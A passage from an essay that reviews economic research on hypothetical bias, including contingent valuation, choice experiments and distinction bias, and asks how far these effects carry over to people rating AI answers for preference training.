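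It is less clear why Schmidt and Bijmolt's average is so low. Their focus on private goods probably doesn't explain it, because Atozou and colleagues found similar medians for private goods (1.41) and public ones (1.39). Schmidt and Bijmolt included only studies with enough detail to weight each result by its precision, which may explain some of the difference.

The meta-analyses agree even less about what makes the bias larger. In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) drew on 131 studies and found more bias for public goods than for private ones. Foster and Burrows (2017) found the opposite, and Atozou and colleagues found no significant difference. The way people make real payments for public goods may explain part of the disagreement. Someone asked to donate to a river fund benefits from the river whether or not she gives, so she may leave the paying to others. Her donation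 then understates what the river is worth to her, and the ratio of hypothetical to real payments exaggerates the bias.

The form of the question probably matters too. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people voted or picked from a list than when they had to name a figure. Penn and Hu found that auctions, despite their reputation, did little better than a referendum question.

In Murphy and colleagues' data, the bias was also larger when people stated larger amounts. Their fitted curve predicts a payment of $3.89 from someone who says they would pay $7.18, but only $10.24 from someone who says $26.55. Some of this may be an artifact, because anything that raises a study's hypothetical figure also raises its ratio of hypothetical to real payment. Murphy and colleagues caution that there is no theory of hypothetical bias for choosing which factors to include in an analysis, and that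 their own results changed depending on which ones they included.

The NOAA panel's report concludes that "No automatic or mechanical calibration of responses seems to be possible," yet Murphy and colleagues' 2003 draft credits the panel with a recommendation to divide survey answers by two. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) still gives the threefold figure as the average overstatement.

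### Overstatement and rankings

Raters of AI answers don't name a price, so a uniform overstatement wouldn't distort their comparisons. If people overstated the value of everything by 40%, they would still rank every pair of goods correctly. Arrow and colleagues noted that market researchers had found surveys better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand, which is encouraging when only a ranking is needed.

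The overstatement varies by type of good. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate that people asked directly what they would pay overstate it by about 9% for convenience goods, which they buy with little thought, and by about 28% for specialty goods, which they search for at length. Suppose a convenience good is worth $11 to someone and a specialty good is worth $10. With those errors, she would say $11.99 and $12.80, and the survey would rank the goods in the wrong order.

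So we can't simply apply a figure such as 1.4 to pairwise comparisons. For them, it matters whether the hypothetical setting favors one kind of answer over another, and an average across goods such as river funds and strawberries provides very little evidence about that.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Survey answers can also fail to reflect how much of a good is on offer, a problem that doesn't depend on whether anybody pays. In a study that Arrow and colleagues found very striking, William Desvousges and his team asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Some people heard that the measures would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answer was about the same in all three groups. An earlier study by Daniel Kahneman had found that people said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes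 in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region.

Economists call this the embedding effect. *Contingent Valuation*, a critical 1994 article by Diamond and Hausman, defines it as a similarity between answers that should differ according to theory. It is separate from hypothetical bias, though the two are easy to confuse, and correcting one doesn't correct the other. If we halve the amounts people said they would pay to save the birds, the three averages are still equal. Conversely, donors in three groups might all say they would give $20 and then really give it, however many birds their money would save. The ratio of stated to real value would then be 1, but the embedding effect would be just as strong.

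Critics say people are paying for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that saving 2,000 birds provides about as much of it as saving 200,000. Defenders of the method blame the survey. It described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may have thought the programs were nearly the same. People may also care less about each additional bird, but the panel doubted that this could explain the result, because it would be odd for the first 2,000 birds to be worth a fair amount and the next 198,000 nothing.

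The panel rejected the apparent remedy of asking each person about several numbers of birds, because respondents who see the numbers together will feel obliged to offer more for more birds, and their answers will look consistent without being more realistic.

Pairwise comparisons of AI answers have the same feature. A rater who sees two answers side by side can notice that only one includes a worked example, and may prefer that answer for this reason. A user normally sees only one answer and might have been equally happy with either. So even a sincere preference can exaggerate how much the difference would matter to the user.

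### Hausman against Carson

The MIT economists Jerry Hausman and Peter Diamond were already critics of contingent valuation in 1994, though Hausman only doubted the method and Diamond thought it hopeless. In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), Hausman wrote that he had come to agree with Diamond.

Hausman has three complaints about these surveys: people overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers show the embedding effect. He considers the last the hardest to solve. He thinks respondents often have no stable preference to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers fix these problems, he would give the surveys "zero weight in public decision-making". For environmental damage, he would let appointed trustees work out what restoration requires, or leave the decision to the political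 process.

Diamond and Hausman had earlier proposed a test of whether answers are consistent. Researchers ask one group what it would pay for project A, a second group what it would pay for project B if A were already in place, and a third group what it would pay for both. The first two amounts should add up to the third. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed this test.

Carson, who had led the Alaska survey, agreed that many surveys are bad but replied that a good one gives people a reason to answer truthfully. If they believe that the government may act on the results and would make everyone pay if it went ahead, a yes-or-no answer has the same incentives as a vote in a real referendum. Carson thinks economists can reasonably treat such an answer as revealed behavior.

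He also argued that some supposed anomalies are not specific to surveys. The gap between what people will pay and what they will accept is about as large in experiments with real transactions. In *From Exxon to BP*, an overview in the same journal issue, Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012) describe how researchers have answered such objections. For example, they point out that a theory that allows for decisions over time also predicts a gap between the two amounts.

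On embedding, Carson notes that a good should be worth less when it comes later in a list. Someone who has already agreed to pay for four environmental projects has less money left and may feel less need for a fifth.

The reply about the gap between paying and accepting is convincing, because real transactions show the same gap. The reply about lists is weaker, because each person in the bird study valued a single program. List order may still explain why people offer less for the fifth project than for the first. Carson and his coauthors believe that well-designed surveys do pick up differences in scale. If so, the fault lies in the bird study's survey, not in the method. His argument about incentives applies only when respondents believe their answers could change something.

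In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) replied to Hausman, arguing only that the debate was still open. Some of the debate has since turned to narrower questions. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) report that the single yes-or-no question still dominates the field, but that each answer provides so little information that the estimates can be imprecise and unreliable.

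Giving the surveys no weight seems too severe. As the NOAA panel said of the strawberry study, a survey that consistently overestimates demand can still be informative about it. Hausman's argument about the birds is stronger, because an economist can scale down exaggerated answers but can't recover a difference that isn't in them.

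## Does asking people to choose between options remove the bias?

Discrete choice experiments are the survey method closest to rating AI answers, because people choose between options without having to name a price. The track record of these experiments is therefore more relevant to AI ratings than the track record of contingent valuation.

Asking people to choose between options doesn't remove hypothetical bias. They still exaggerate how willing they are to buy anything at all, but they often trade one feature off against another much as they do with real money. In some studies, the hypothetical setting also changes these trade-offs, and the survey can then rank the options in the wrong order.

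### One choice task

Suppose a researcher in a supermarket shows a shopper this card and asks which steak she would buy, if either.

| | Steak A | Steak B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Guaranteed tender | Ordinary |
| Price | $6 | $4 |

She can choose A, B or neither, which is called an opt-out. She then sees more cards with other combinations of quality and price, including some where the tender steak costs no more than the ordinary one. If it always cost more, the researcher couldn't tell whether shoppers who passed it over didn't care about tenderness or weren't willing to pay for it.

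The researcher assumes that the utility of buying a steak is

constant + (quality weight × quality) − (price weight × price),

where quality is 1 for a tender steak and 0 for an ordinary one. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, so the constant represents how much shoppers want a steak at all.

Researchers calculate the weights from the share of shoppers who choose each option. Suppose 73% of buyers choose the tender steak when both steaks cost $4. The constant and the price are the same for both, so only quality can explain the difference. A share of 73% corresponds to a lead of 1, so the quality weight is 1. Now suppose buyers split evenly when the tender steak costs $6, as on the card. The extra $2 cancels a lead of 1, so the price weight is 0.5 per dollar. The share of shoppers who choose neither steak determines the constant. Real data are never this tidy, so researchers fit the weights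 with software, much as developers train a reward model.

### Total and marginal value

Dividing the quality weight by the price weight gives $2. This is the marginal willingness to pay for tenderness, the most a typical shopper would pay extra for a tender steak instead of an ordinary one. Her total willingness to pay for a tender steak is the most she would pay for it rather than go without.

Suppose the researcher runs the experiment in two versions. In the real version, she draws one card at random at the end, and the shopper has to buy whatever she chose on it. In the hypothetical version, nobody buys anything. The weights for quality and price turn out the same in both, but the constant is 1 when the choice is real and 2 when it is hypothetical. Total willingness to pay for the tender steak is the price that brings its utility down to 0:

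real: (1 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = $4

hypothetical: (2 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = $6

The hypothetical version overstates the value of the steak by half. Tenderness is still worth $2 in both versions. If both steaks cost $4, the model predicts these choices:

| | Tender steak | Ordinary steak | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Hypothetical | 58% | 21% | 21% |

Half as many people refuse to buy a steak when the choice is hypothetical as when it is real. But among those who do buy, 73% choose the tender steak in both cases.

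Lusk and Schroeder (2004), in *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?*, found roughly this pattern with ribeye steaks of differing quality. People were more likely to choose a steak when they wouldn't have to pay for it, so hypothetical choices overstated total willingness to pay. But the amount they would pay for better quality generally did not differ statistically significantly between hypothetical and real choices. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 tests of choice experiments and found the same pattern in many of them, including a 2006 experiment with salmon fillets.

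The exaggeration can be large. *Using respondent uncertainty to mitigate hypothetical bias in a stated choice experiment* (Ready, Champ and Lawton, 2010) estimated that willingness to pay for a public good, the rehabilitation of land after wildfires, was three times as high when the choices were hypothetical as when people had to pay. According to Haghani and colleagues, the students in the hypothetical version also chose to donate about three times as often.

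If raters exaggerate the value of every AI answer by the same amount, asking them to choose between two answers removes the bias, because the exaggeration cancels out. But it cancels out only because the choice doesn't measure how much they value either answer.

A developer could add a "neither" button, as NVIDIA did, but the steak and wildfire studies are a reason to treat the results with caution. Even when they can opt out, people may accept an answer in a rating task that they wouldn't bother to use. Haghani and colleagues counted 11 consumer studies with a significant bias, 8 of which had included an opt-out or a similar option.

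### Differences in noise

Researchers can't directly compare the weights from a survey with the weights from real purchases, because the two kinds of choice differ in scale, meaning how strongly choices follow the measured features rather than chance. The shopper sees only quality and price on the survey card, but in the shop she may be in a hurry, dislike the look of one steak or reach for whichever is nearest. The model treats these other influences as noise, and more noise shrinks every weight in the same proportion.

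Suppose the weights from real purchases were 0.5 for tenderness and 0.25 for price, half as large as those from the survey. Shoppers would still pay up to $2 more for the tender steak (0.5 ÷ 0.25), so the smaller weight on tenderness would not mean they cared half as much about it. At equal prices, the tender steak's share of purchases would fall from 73% to 62%, but it would still outsell the other steak.

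Haghani and colleagues found few points on which studies in different fields broadly agree, but one is that scale differs between hypothetical and real choices. Mark and Swait compared doctors' survey choices between alcoholism medications with the prescriptions they had actually written, and found that the weights were equal after allowing for scale. Two studies from the 1990s reached much the same conclusion about where people go for water sports and for moose hunting.

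Survey answers can be noisy too. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* describes a replication of eight prominent studies that used choice tasks of this kind. Its results closely matched the published ones, but individual answers contained a lot of measurement error, which can bias the studies' estimates.

Real money doesn't guarantee careful choices either. In a 2014 experiment, one of the 57 tests, Luchini and Watson used an invented good with a set cash value, so each task had a right answer. Participants often failed to choose the option that paid best, and neither monetary incentives nor a clearer display of the features helped much.

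Noise that affects every comparison equally is fairly harmless to a reward model. Careless raters shrink the gaps between the answers' scores, but the order of the answers stays the same. Noise does more harm when it varies by request. If raters find legal questions harder to judge than recipes, the reward model will score good and bad legal answers closer together than good and bad recipes, even though the legal answer may matter far more to the user.

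### Fifty-seven tests in four fields

To be included in the review, a study had to compare hypothetical choices with more realistic ones on at least one measure, such as feature weights, willingness to pay or predicted market shares. Haghani and colleagues called a result mixed if a study found significant bias on one measure and little on another. Their appendices give these totals:

| Field | Tests | Significant bias | Mixed | No significant bias |
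|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Transport | 14 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Environment | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Health | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

A tally like this shows how often researchers detected a bias, not how large it was, because a big study can detect even a trivial bias, while a serious one can be missed if the study is small.

The tests also varied in how realistic they were. Most of the environmental and consumer tests used the random draw described above, in which one of the participant's choices becomes binding. These participants still knew they were in an experiment, and they often paid with money the researchers had just given them. Including the review's 12 psychology and neuroscience experiments, only 7 of the 69 tests used choices that people had made in ordinary life without interference from researchers.

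Health is the field where people's survey choices have best predicted what they do. In one test, a model fitted to patients' survey choices correctly predicted whether 83% of them would accept treatment for latent tuberculosis. If nearly all of them accepted, though, predicting "yes" for everybody would also have done well. In another, parents' survey choices predicted satisfactorily who would have a newborn vaccinated, but not who would refuse. A study of chlamydia screening found a significant difference between how many women intended to have the test and how many had it.

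Haghani and colleagues suspect that people take questions about their health more seriously than questions about pasta. That may be right, but the health studies were also less likely to detect bias, because all ten compared people's survey answers with the same people's real decisions. Someone who has already accepted a treatment may choose it again in a survey partly to be consistent. An environmental study in the review found a smaller bias when the same people made both the hypothetical and the real choices.

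In transport, the only two tests without significant bias concerned escape routes in an evacuation, where no money was involved. In their review, Haghani and colleagues suggest that choices without a financial trade-off may be less prone to bias. This would be encouraging for AI ratings, which don't involve prices either. But this is too little evidence to rely on, because the same two researchers, including the review's lead author, ran both tests on the same kind of problem.

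The environmental results are hard to sum up, partly because the studies differ on basic conditions, such as whether people believed their answers could matter. In a tree-planting experiment described in *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau concluded that people can answer truthfully if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

Economists also disagree about whether choice tasks produce less bias than direct questions about price. Meta-analyses by Murphy and colleagues and by Penn and Hu suggest that they do, but another from 2012 found no support for this. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the reverse for consumer goods. *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's marketing institute, IfM, reports that indirect methods such as choice experiments overstated valuations by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did.

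This dispute matters less for rankings than for prices, because it mostly concerns what people would pay for a whole product.

### When the winner changes

So far the example has assumed that the hypothetical setting affects every option equally. Suppose now that some steaks have an animal-welfare label. With real money, the label has a weight of 0.5, so shoppers would pay $1 for it. In the survey its weight is 1.5, which makes it worth $3. The researcher offers a tender steak without the label and an ordinary steak with it, at the same price. The tender steak's lead is

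real: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so 62% of buyers choose it

hypothetical: 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so 38% of buyers choose it

The wrong steak now wins the survey. Only a change in the relative weights can reverse the ranking, because a larger constant cancels out and a change in scale makes a lead bigger or smaller without reversing it. Collecting more survey answers would just make the researcher more confident in the wrong result.

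Ethical features seem especially prone to this. *Self-Image and Valuation of Moral Goods* (Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, 2011) compared choices about contributions to a project run by the conservation group WWF with choices about a restaurant voucher. People's marginal willingness to pay for the WWF contribution was significantly higher when the choice was hypothetical, but there was no such difference for the voucher.

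They explain this by saying that people get satisfaction from thinking of themselves as good, and that a hypothetical choice lets them have it without giving up any money. *Self Image and Choice Experiments* (Svedsäter and Johansson-Stenman, 2003) describes an earlier experiment with two WWF campaigns. People who chose hypothetically valued the contributions most, and people who made real choices from the start valued them least. People who made real choices after hypothetical ones fell in between, perhaps because they felt some pressure to live up to what they had just said.

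The 2011 study also found evidence that people value a moral good more in an experiment than outside it, even when they pay with real money. If so, tests that use real laboratory payments as their standard will understate the bias for moral goods.

The bias is not confined to morality. In an experiment on food additives by Aoki and colleagues, which Haghani and colleagues summarize, information about taste had more influence on people who had to buy the food and eat it. Information about health risks had more influence on people who were choosing hypothetically. A survey about such a product might therefore recommend the safer recipe when customers would in fact buy the tastier one. (Whether they *should* buy the tastier one is a separate question, and someone who judges by informed reflection might side with the survey.)

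Raters of AI answers might do something similar. A paragraph of warnings may look responsible to a rater who will never act on the answer, while someone who needs to fix a boiler tonight may care more about whether the steps are easy to follow. None of these experiments involved AI, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests which features to check.

With travel time, people often err in the other direction and understate what they would pay. Brownstone and Small compared survey answers with drivers' behavior on real toll roads and found that the value of time estimated from the surveys was less than half that estimated from the behavior. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, students could pay to avoid waiting. The hypothetical and real versions differed only in that the real choices determined how long the students waited and how much money they received. The value of time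 in the hypothetical version was 70% of that in the real one.

An error of that size can reverse the predicted choice. Suppose a toll road costs $4 and saves 20 minutes, and a driver values her time at $15 an hour. The 20 minutes are worth $5 to her, so she pays the toll. If a survey puts the value of her time at only 70% of the true figure, or $10.50 an hour, the 20 minutes appear to be worth $3.50, and anyone relying on that estimate would predict that she takes the slow road.

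One explanation is that people who answer a survey in comfort fail to imagine how much they will hate the traffic. Kang and Camerer found a similar reversal with unpleasant food. People paid more to avoid eating it when they would really have had to eat it. Another possibility is that drivers who oppose tolls deliberately refuse them in surveys. The direction of the error varies even within transport. A study of commuters in Sydney found that survey answers about public transport overstated the value of time, while those about driving were close to real behavior.

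These results make hypothetical bias difficult to correct with one general rule. Lowering the weight of every attractive feature would make the estimates for travel time less accurate.

### Votes on Swiss citizenship

Swiss citizenship referendums provide one of the most direct tests of feature weights. Until 2003, some municipalities held votes on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin and command of the language. They accepted or rejected the applicants one at a time, by secret ballot.

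Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes as a standard. They knew what the leaflets told voters, so they could estimate how much each characteristic affected the result. Researchers can rarely do this with purchases, because a shopper may be responding to something that isn't in the data.

Country of origin mattered most by far. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education reduced the chance of rejection by about 3 points. Sex, age and years since arrival made almost no difference.

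In 2014 the team recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities for an online survey about invented applicants. Each person completed ten tasks in one of five formats. Some people read a paragraph about one or two applicants, and others saw the same information in a table. In four formats, people accepted or rejected each applicant separately. In the fifth, they saw two applicants in a table and had to choose one. The analysis used only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the old referendums.

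Hainmueller and colleagues judged that the survey results matched the votes remarkably well. The best format showed two applicants side by side in a table and let respondents accept or reject each one. On average, its estimates of each characteristic's effect were within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. This average slightly overstates the survey's accuracy, because many of the real effects were close to zero and a survey could match those by finding no effect. An error of 2 points is small compared with a penalty of 15 to 19 points, but large compared with the 3-point effect of education.

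Still, this was a hard test, because more than ten years had passed since the referendums and respondents had an obvious reason to hide any prejudice. If wanting to look good always distorted people's answers, the survey should have shown a much smaller penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants than the votes did. The close match suggests that the distortion in the WWF experiments does not affect every question with a moral side, although the privacy of an online survey may also have made it easier to be honest.

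The results support showing people two options together, as developers do with AI answers, but give less support to making people pick one. Hainmueller and colleagues note that the forced choice perhaps differs most from the real referendums, in which voters could accept or reject as many applicants as they liked. Similarly, a user doesn't have to use either of two AI answers.

The Swiss voters also resemble raters in that they were deciding about somebody else. The applicants had far more at stake than the voters did. The survey reproduced the voters' decisions, including their discrimination by country of origin, so its accuracy doesn't show that the applicants got what they deserved.

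### More recent tests

Newer studies don't clearly show when hypothetical choices can be trusted. In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold reviewed 16 studies that compared responses to described situations with real actions, in areas such as hiring and deviant behavior. The results varied widely, and Möller and Petzold propose that social norms and the burden of acting explain when the surveys predict behavior.

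One encouraging experiment, by Fallucchi and colleagues (2026), used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by letting the other down, though both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. How people played a hypothetical version strongly predicted how they behaved when money was at stake. The game isn't a choice experiment, but the result shows that hypothetical answers can be informative even when a decision has an ethical element.

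Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, got a less encouraging result. In 2022 they asked 1,000 people in Hungary to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to donate their social media data to various hypothetical research projects. About nine months later, they invited the same people to take part in a real project. Of the 769 who were eligible, 62% agreed to share their data but only 21% did. Stated willingness correlated with taking part at just 0.28.

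Attitudes predicted what people said better than demographic characteristics did, but the reverse was true for what people did. This tests whether people opt in, the decision where the steak and wildfire experiments also found the largest errors. It doesn't show that people misjudged features of the projects, such as the payment, because the comparison was between kinds of people and there was only one real project.

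Much of the gap probably came from the work involved. To take part, people had to request their files from Facebook and Google, download them and upload them to the researchers' website. Another 17% of those eligible consented but never started the upload, and 24% gave up during it. Many AI answers also take effort to act on. A rater can prefer the more ambitious of two exercise plans without having to follow it.

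## Which causes of hypothetical bias are present when people rate AI answers?

Economists have documented hypothetical bias for steaks, rivers and toll roads. Applying their results to raters requires an argument by analogy:

1. People often choose differently when nothing depends on the choice.
2. When raters compare AI answers, little that they care about depends on the choice.
3. This sometimes changes which answer wins.

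If all three premises are true, raters sometimes pick an answer that users would not have picked for themselves.

The first premise is well supported if it claims only that hypothetical valuations often differ from real ones. *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, by Little, Broadbent and Berrens, covers 225 comparisons of the two from 96 studies. The original researchers reported a significant gap in about 61% of these comparisons. The other two premises need more support.

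### Does anything depend on the choice?

Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, argue that economists use the word "hypothetical" too loosely. They divide survey questions into consequential and inconsequential ones. A question is consequential if the respondent believes her answer might influence a decision she cares about. Otherwise, every answer leaves her equally well off, so economic theory can't predict which one she will give.

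Suppose a town asks residents whether to build a playground for a tax of $30 each. The playground is worth $50 to Maria, so she would gain $20 if the town built it. If her "yes" raises the chance of that by one in a thousand, saying yes is worth 2 cents to her. This gives her a tiny incentive to answer truthfully, however her neighbors vote. If her answer has no influence, she has no such incentive.

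The argument works if Maria cares about the outcome, the town can make her pay, the question is a yes-or-no vote on one project, and more yes votes make the project more likely. Otherwise she may have a reason to mislead. Carson and Groves use this to explain why surveys overpredict sales of new products but make people look too sensitive to the prices of existing ones. Someone who might want a new product gains by sounding keen, because the company may then launch it and she can still decide not to buy. If the product is already in the shops, she gains by sounding reluctant, because the price may then fall.

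Some evidence supports the theory. Little and colleagues found that a significant gap was about 31 percentage points less likely in referendums on public goods than in yes-or-no questions about buying private ones. Carson and Groves also cite a Rhode Island survey in which 48% of respondents supported a water supply project at a price of $250. In the binding referendum that followed, 46% of voters supported it.

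*Truth in Consequentiality* describes a more direct test. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau asked 220 people in Quebec City to vote yes or no on 12 tree-planting projects. The projects differed in length, number of rows, location (beside a stream or a road) and cost to the voter (C$10 to C$75). In the main paid version, a die roll picked one project after the voting, and the share of yes votes set its chance of going ahead. If it went ahead, everyone paid. Nobody paid in the survey version, but the organizers told participants in every version that policymakers would see the results.

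People valued a roadside planting 600 meters long and three rows wide at an average of C$45.05 when they had to pay and C$59.63 in a survey version where they didn't. Vossler and colleagues then asked how much people thought the authorities would take their choices into account. Of the 55 people in the survey version, 30 expected their choices to have at least a moderate influence, and their valuations did not differ significantly from those of people who paid.

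The experiment had only 30 people, so it could have missed a real difference. Vossler and colleagues also didn't assign the beliefs at random, so people who trusted the authorities may have differed in other ways. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) reports a voting experiment whose results were also consistent with the theory.

Carson and Groves think most laboratory tests of hypothetical bias are irrelevant to good surveys, because the tests use obviously inconsequential questions. But if rating AI answers is also inconsequential for the rater, those tests are relevant to the ratings.

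Ratings have some influence, because developers train models on them. But the theory also requires the rater to care about the result, and she is rarely affected by the answers of the model she helps to train. Even if she uses the model, her choice is only one of thousands used to train it.

A rater probably cares about keeping her job. If her employer checks her choices against its own researchers' choices, as OpenAI did, she has a reason to choose whatever she thinks the checker would choose. Her answer is then consequential in Carson and Groves's sense, but the decision at stake is whether she keeps her job. This incentive makes her more careful, but it makes her more accurate about what users value only if the checker understands them.

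Strategic answering is probably a minor problem among paid raters. With only two answers, a rater who wants the model to improve usually does best by choosing the one she thinks is better. With three or more, she might abandon a favorite that has no chance and support her second choice. Voters on a public leaderboard have more opportunity to answer strategically. Someone who wants a particular company to win, and recognizes its model's style, could vote for that model regardless of which answer is better.

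### Bias that cancels out

The premise that the winner changes is the weakest of the three, because people's relative trade-offs often stay similar in hypothetical choices. In the tree-planting study, for example, people in the survey version valued an extra row of trees 41% more, extra length 62% more and a streamside location 63% more than people in the main paid version did.

Those are large errors, but they mostly cancel out when we compare one project with another. Two extra rows were worth as much as 640 extra meters to people who paid, and as much as 560 to people who didn't. If we ignore cost and rank the 12 combinations of length, rows and location by their estimated value, the order is identical in both versions. (There is some luck in this, since another of the paid versions gives a slightly different order.)

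So a cause of hypothetical bias can be present in rating and still do no harm, unless it favors one answer over the other.

### Effort, appearances and experience

Haghani and colleagues list the causes that researchers have proposed, and note that there is no consensus about which of them drive the bias.

The most obvious cause is that respondents give up nothing when they make a hypothetical choice. Raters of AI answers have no price to ignore, but they can ignore the time, effort and risk involved in using an answer. For instance, a rater comparing two exercise plans is likely to give too little weight to how hard the workouts are, which favors the more ambitious plan.

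The rater does have to spend time and effort reading. If her employer pays her by the task, she earns more per hour by skimming, and may judge an answer by its headings and length. Haghani and colleagues mention low effort and simplifying shortcuts as possible sources of bias in surveys too.

Respondents may also want to look good. Raters know that their employer can see their choices, which may make an answer full of warnings more appealing. People sometimes claim to be more virtuous than they are, but not always. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could keep money if someone else received an electric shock, and they kept more of it when the money and shocks were real. In another experiment, people cheated less on a maths task than they had predicted. The wish to look good probably favors cautious answers to sensitive requests, but it should hardly affect ratings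 of recipes.

Unfamiliarity is another likely cause. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that models of the bias improved substantially when they included task familiarity and contextual cues. Raters are less likely to have experience with some tasks, such as disputing a tax bill, than with others, such as cooking dinner. Hiring specialists, as NVIDIA did for science and code, should help.

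Specialists may still be unfamiliar with the user's state of mind. Psychologists use the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for people's failure, when calm, to predict what they will want when angry, hungry or in pain. A rater who reads Ruth's request about her resignation letter doesn't share her anger, and may find the encouraging answer reckless even though Ruth would have chosen it that evening. The rater is mistaken if the standard is what Ruth would have chosen, but may be a better judge than Ruth was if the standard is what she would want after informed reflection.

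Finally, a rater cannot learn from using the answer. A shopper who dislikes a steak can buy a different one next time. In a study that Haghani and colleagues summarize, Araña and León used a choice experiment on corporate social responsibility to predict market shares. The early predictions were very accurate, but the real shares later changed in ways that the hypothetical data could not reproduce.

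A rater usually doesn't find out whether the advice in an answer worked, such as whether the boiler started or the exercise plan lasted beyond the first week. She could therefore reward the same mistake for months if the answers containing it read well. This lack of feedback seems to be a stronger cause of hypothetical bias in rating than in many surveys, where people choose between things they have bought before.

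### Two answers on the screen

Surveys can also exaggerate the importance of whatever they draw attention to. Rating instructions may do this by naming the qualities to look for. NVIDIA's raters also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) cites earlier research suggesting that people who have to analyze their reasons give too much weight to features that are easy to put into words. For example, it is easier to write that an answer has more examples than to write that it would have calmed the rater down.

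Seeing a second answer may distort raters' choices more than the instructions do. Raters compare two answers side by side, which psychologists call joint evaluation, while users normally see one answer alone, which is called separate evaluation. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
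| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for B. Among students who saw only one, those who saw A offered more than those who saw B. Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

The evidence for a difference between the two groups who saw only one dictionary was fairly weak (p = 0.1), although the reversal as a whole was highly significant. A second experiment, about hiring a programmer, gave clearer evidence on separate evaluation. One candidate had better grades but had written only 10 programs in the required language, while the other had written 70. People who saw both candidates offered somewhat more to the experienced one, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the candidate with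 better grades offered much more. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many studies with reversals of this kind.

Suppose one AI answer lists eight career ideas in a curt tone, and another lists five in a friendly tone. A rater who sees both can tell which has more ideas. A user who gets only one list is unlikely to count the ideas, but will notice the tone. The rater may therefore choose the curt answer even if the user would have been happier with the friendly one.

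Hsee and Zhang explain when such errors are most likely. They asked students to imagine having written a book of poems and selling it on campus. Some students considered several sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Others saw only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all figures seen together | Happiness, one figure seen alone |
|---|---|---|
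| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

People who saw the figures side by side thought 240 sales looked far better than 80, but people who saw only one figure were about equally happy whichever it was. Hsee and Zhang call this exaggeration of differences "distinction bias". They expect it when options differ in degree, such as 80 or 240 sales, and much less when they differ in kind, such as some sales or none.

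Everyone in this experiment imagined the sales, including the people who saw only one figure. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated it in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and got the same pattern. They also repeated a second experiment, and FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the project's overall outcome as mixed.

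The theory predicts that raters of AI answers will exaggerate small differences in length, polish or the number of examples. They should judge more reliably whether an answer addresses the question at all. A developer could test this by showing some people both answers and others only one, then checking whether the same answer is rated higher in both groups.

Even if the winner changes, the people who saw one answer may not be the better judges. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so its owner could throw out the broken ones and still have more. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Likewise, a rater who sees both of Ruth's answers can notice that only one mentions her bonus, while Ruth, who sees only the encouraging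 answer, doesn't know that anything is missing.

### What raters think the system can do

A choice can also depend on what the respondent expects to happen afterwards. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* models people who take a survey seriously but doubt that the policy would work. If someone would pay $50 for a clean lake but thinks the cleanup has a 60% chance of success, the model predicts they will state a value of $30, which understates what a clean lake is worth to them.

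In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) raise a similar problem for raters. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who watches the car drive both roads safely may prefer the short one. But if the trained car will sometimes swerve, her preference could teach it to take the short road and lead it to drive off the cliff. In their theory, a rater should ideally keep in mind the best performance the trained system can achieve, which may be well short of perfect.

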